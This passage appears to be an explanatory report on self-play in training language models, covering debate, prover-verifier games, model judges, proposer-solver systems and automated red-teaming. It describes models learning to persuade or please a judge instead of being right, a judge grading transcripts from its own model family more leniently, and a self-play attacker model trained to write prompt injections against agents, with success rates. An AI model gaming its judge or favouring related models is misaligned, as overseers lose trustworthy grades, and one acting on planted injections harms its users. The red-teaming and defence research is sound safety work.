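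Competition between models can also help check answers, which is the use of self-play that Sutskever found most promising in 2025. The best-known proposal is debate, from 2018, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge decides which made the better case. The game is zero-sum, like Dota, so each copy has a reason to expose the other's errors. This might let a person judge an answer they couldn't have worked out alone. *SPADE* (2026) describes debate as a safety mechanism grounded in self-play.

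In debate, a judge picks the debater who argued better instead of checking whether an answer is right, so the method works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Unlike the program that scored Dota, a judge can be wrong, and a debater that trains against the same judge for long enough may learn what persuades the judge instead of what is true.

In prover-verifier games, a related approach, a prover writes a solution and a verifier judges whether it is correct. Both Zhao et al. and Liu et al. cite a 2024 experiment that used such adversarial training to make a model's solutions more legible. This helps anyone who has to check a model's work, though more legible solutions aren't necessarily correct more often.

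The simplest arrangement is to let one model grade answers, sometimes its own. This costs little and works even for subjects without an automatic check, but training then rewards any answers the judge rates highly, even wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues avoided learned judges for this reason and used Python to check answers. Judges can also be biased toward related models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when it was told that Claude had written them. Even a small bias in the reward can add up over many rounds of training.

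### How far has each approach got by late 2026?

Proposer-and-solver training has spread quickly to subjects where something outside the model can settle the answer. A 2024 system called Minimo had already applied the idea to formal mathematics, with one agent posing conjectures and another trying to prove them. The work of 2026 covers a much wider range:

- **Searching for information:** *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to answer questions by searching. Without any human-written training questions, they matched or beat strong agents that had them.
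- **Understanding images:** *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder that writes programs to draw the pictures that the solver has to interpret. It reports improvements on a wide range of tests.
- **Planning and scheduling problems:** In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimization problem in words, together with a mathematical version and code to solve it. The solver sees only the words and has to reconstruct the rest.
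- **Connecting facts:** *Evolve on Graph* (2026) starts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The proposer turns a chain of links into a question without naming the facts in the middle.

Matching supervised training in search is probably the strongest of these results, because search is a task people actually want done. The R-Zero, Absolute Zero and SPIRAL experiments all used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and no company has said it uses such a method to make a leading model more capable.

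Self-play is further behind in subjects where a program can't check the answers. *J-Zero* (2026) describes these subjects as substantially less explored. It trains a judge along with the challenger and the solver, so that the standard of judgment can improve as the answers do.

The most advanced use of self-play is in security. AI agents that read web pages and emails can come across prompt injections, instructions an attacker has planted there to make the agent do something its user never asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to write such attacks by self-play, using as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. Training rewarded GPT-Red for making a defending model fail, and rewarded the defenders for resisting the attack while still finishing the original task, so they could not win by refusing to do anything.

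OpenAI calls GPT-Red's training self-play, although GPT-Red faced a varied group of defenders rather than copies of itself. The method resembles the league that trained AlphaStar, in which some agents were trained only to find weaknesses in others. When OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on new scenarios, GPT-Red successfully attacked an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of them, while the human testers succeeded in 13%.

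OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks after training. As the Go experiments showed, though, a system can become very good at beating the attacker it trained against and still lose to a new one. New attackers can be effective against language models too. In Anthropic's tests, a newly strengthened attacker found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios. Extra safeguards reduced its success rate from 91% of attempts to 18% but did not fully protect any scenario.

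OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, which resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. This cut failures from about one in 27 to one in 476. Astra also refused at a high rate in a separate test of prompts meant to extract harmful help, half of which came from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data. That result is better evidence of general robustness than Astra's record against GPT-Red.

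OpenAI now uses self-play as part of training the models it sells, but only to find and fix weaknesses. Its tests found no change in the models' general abilities after the GPT-Red training.
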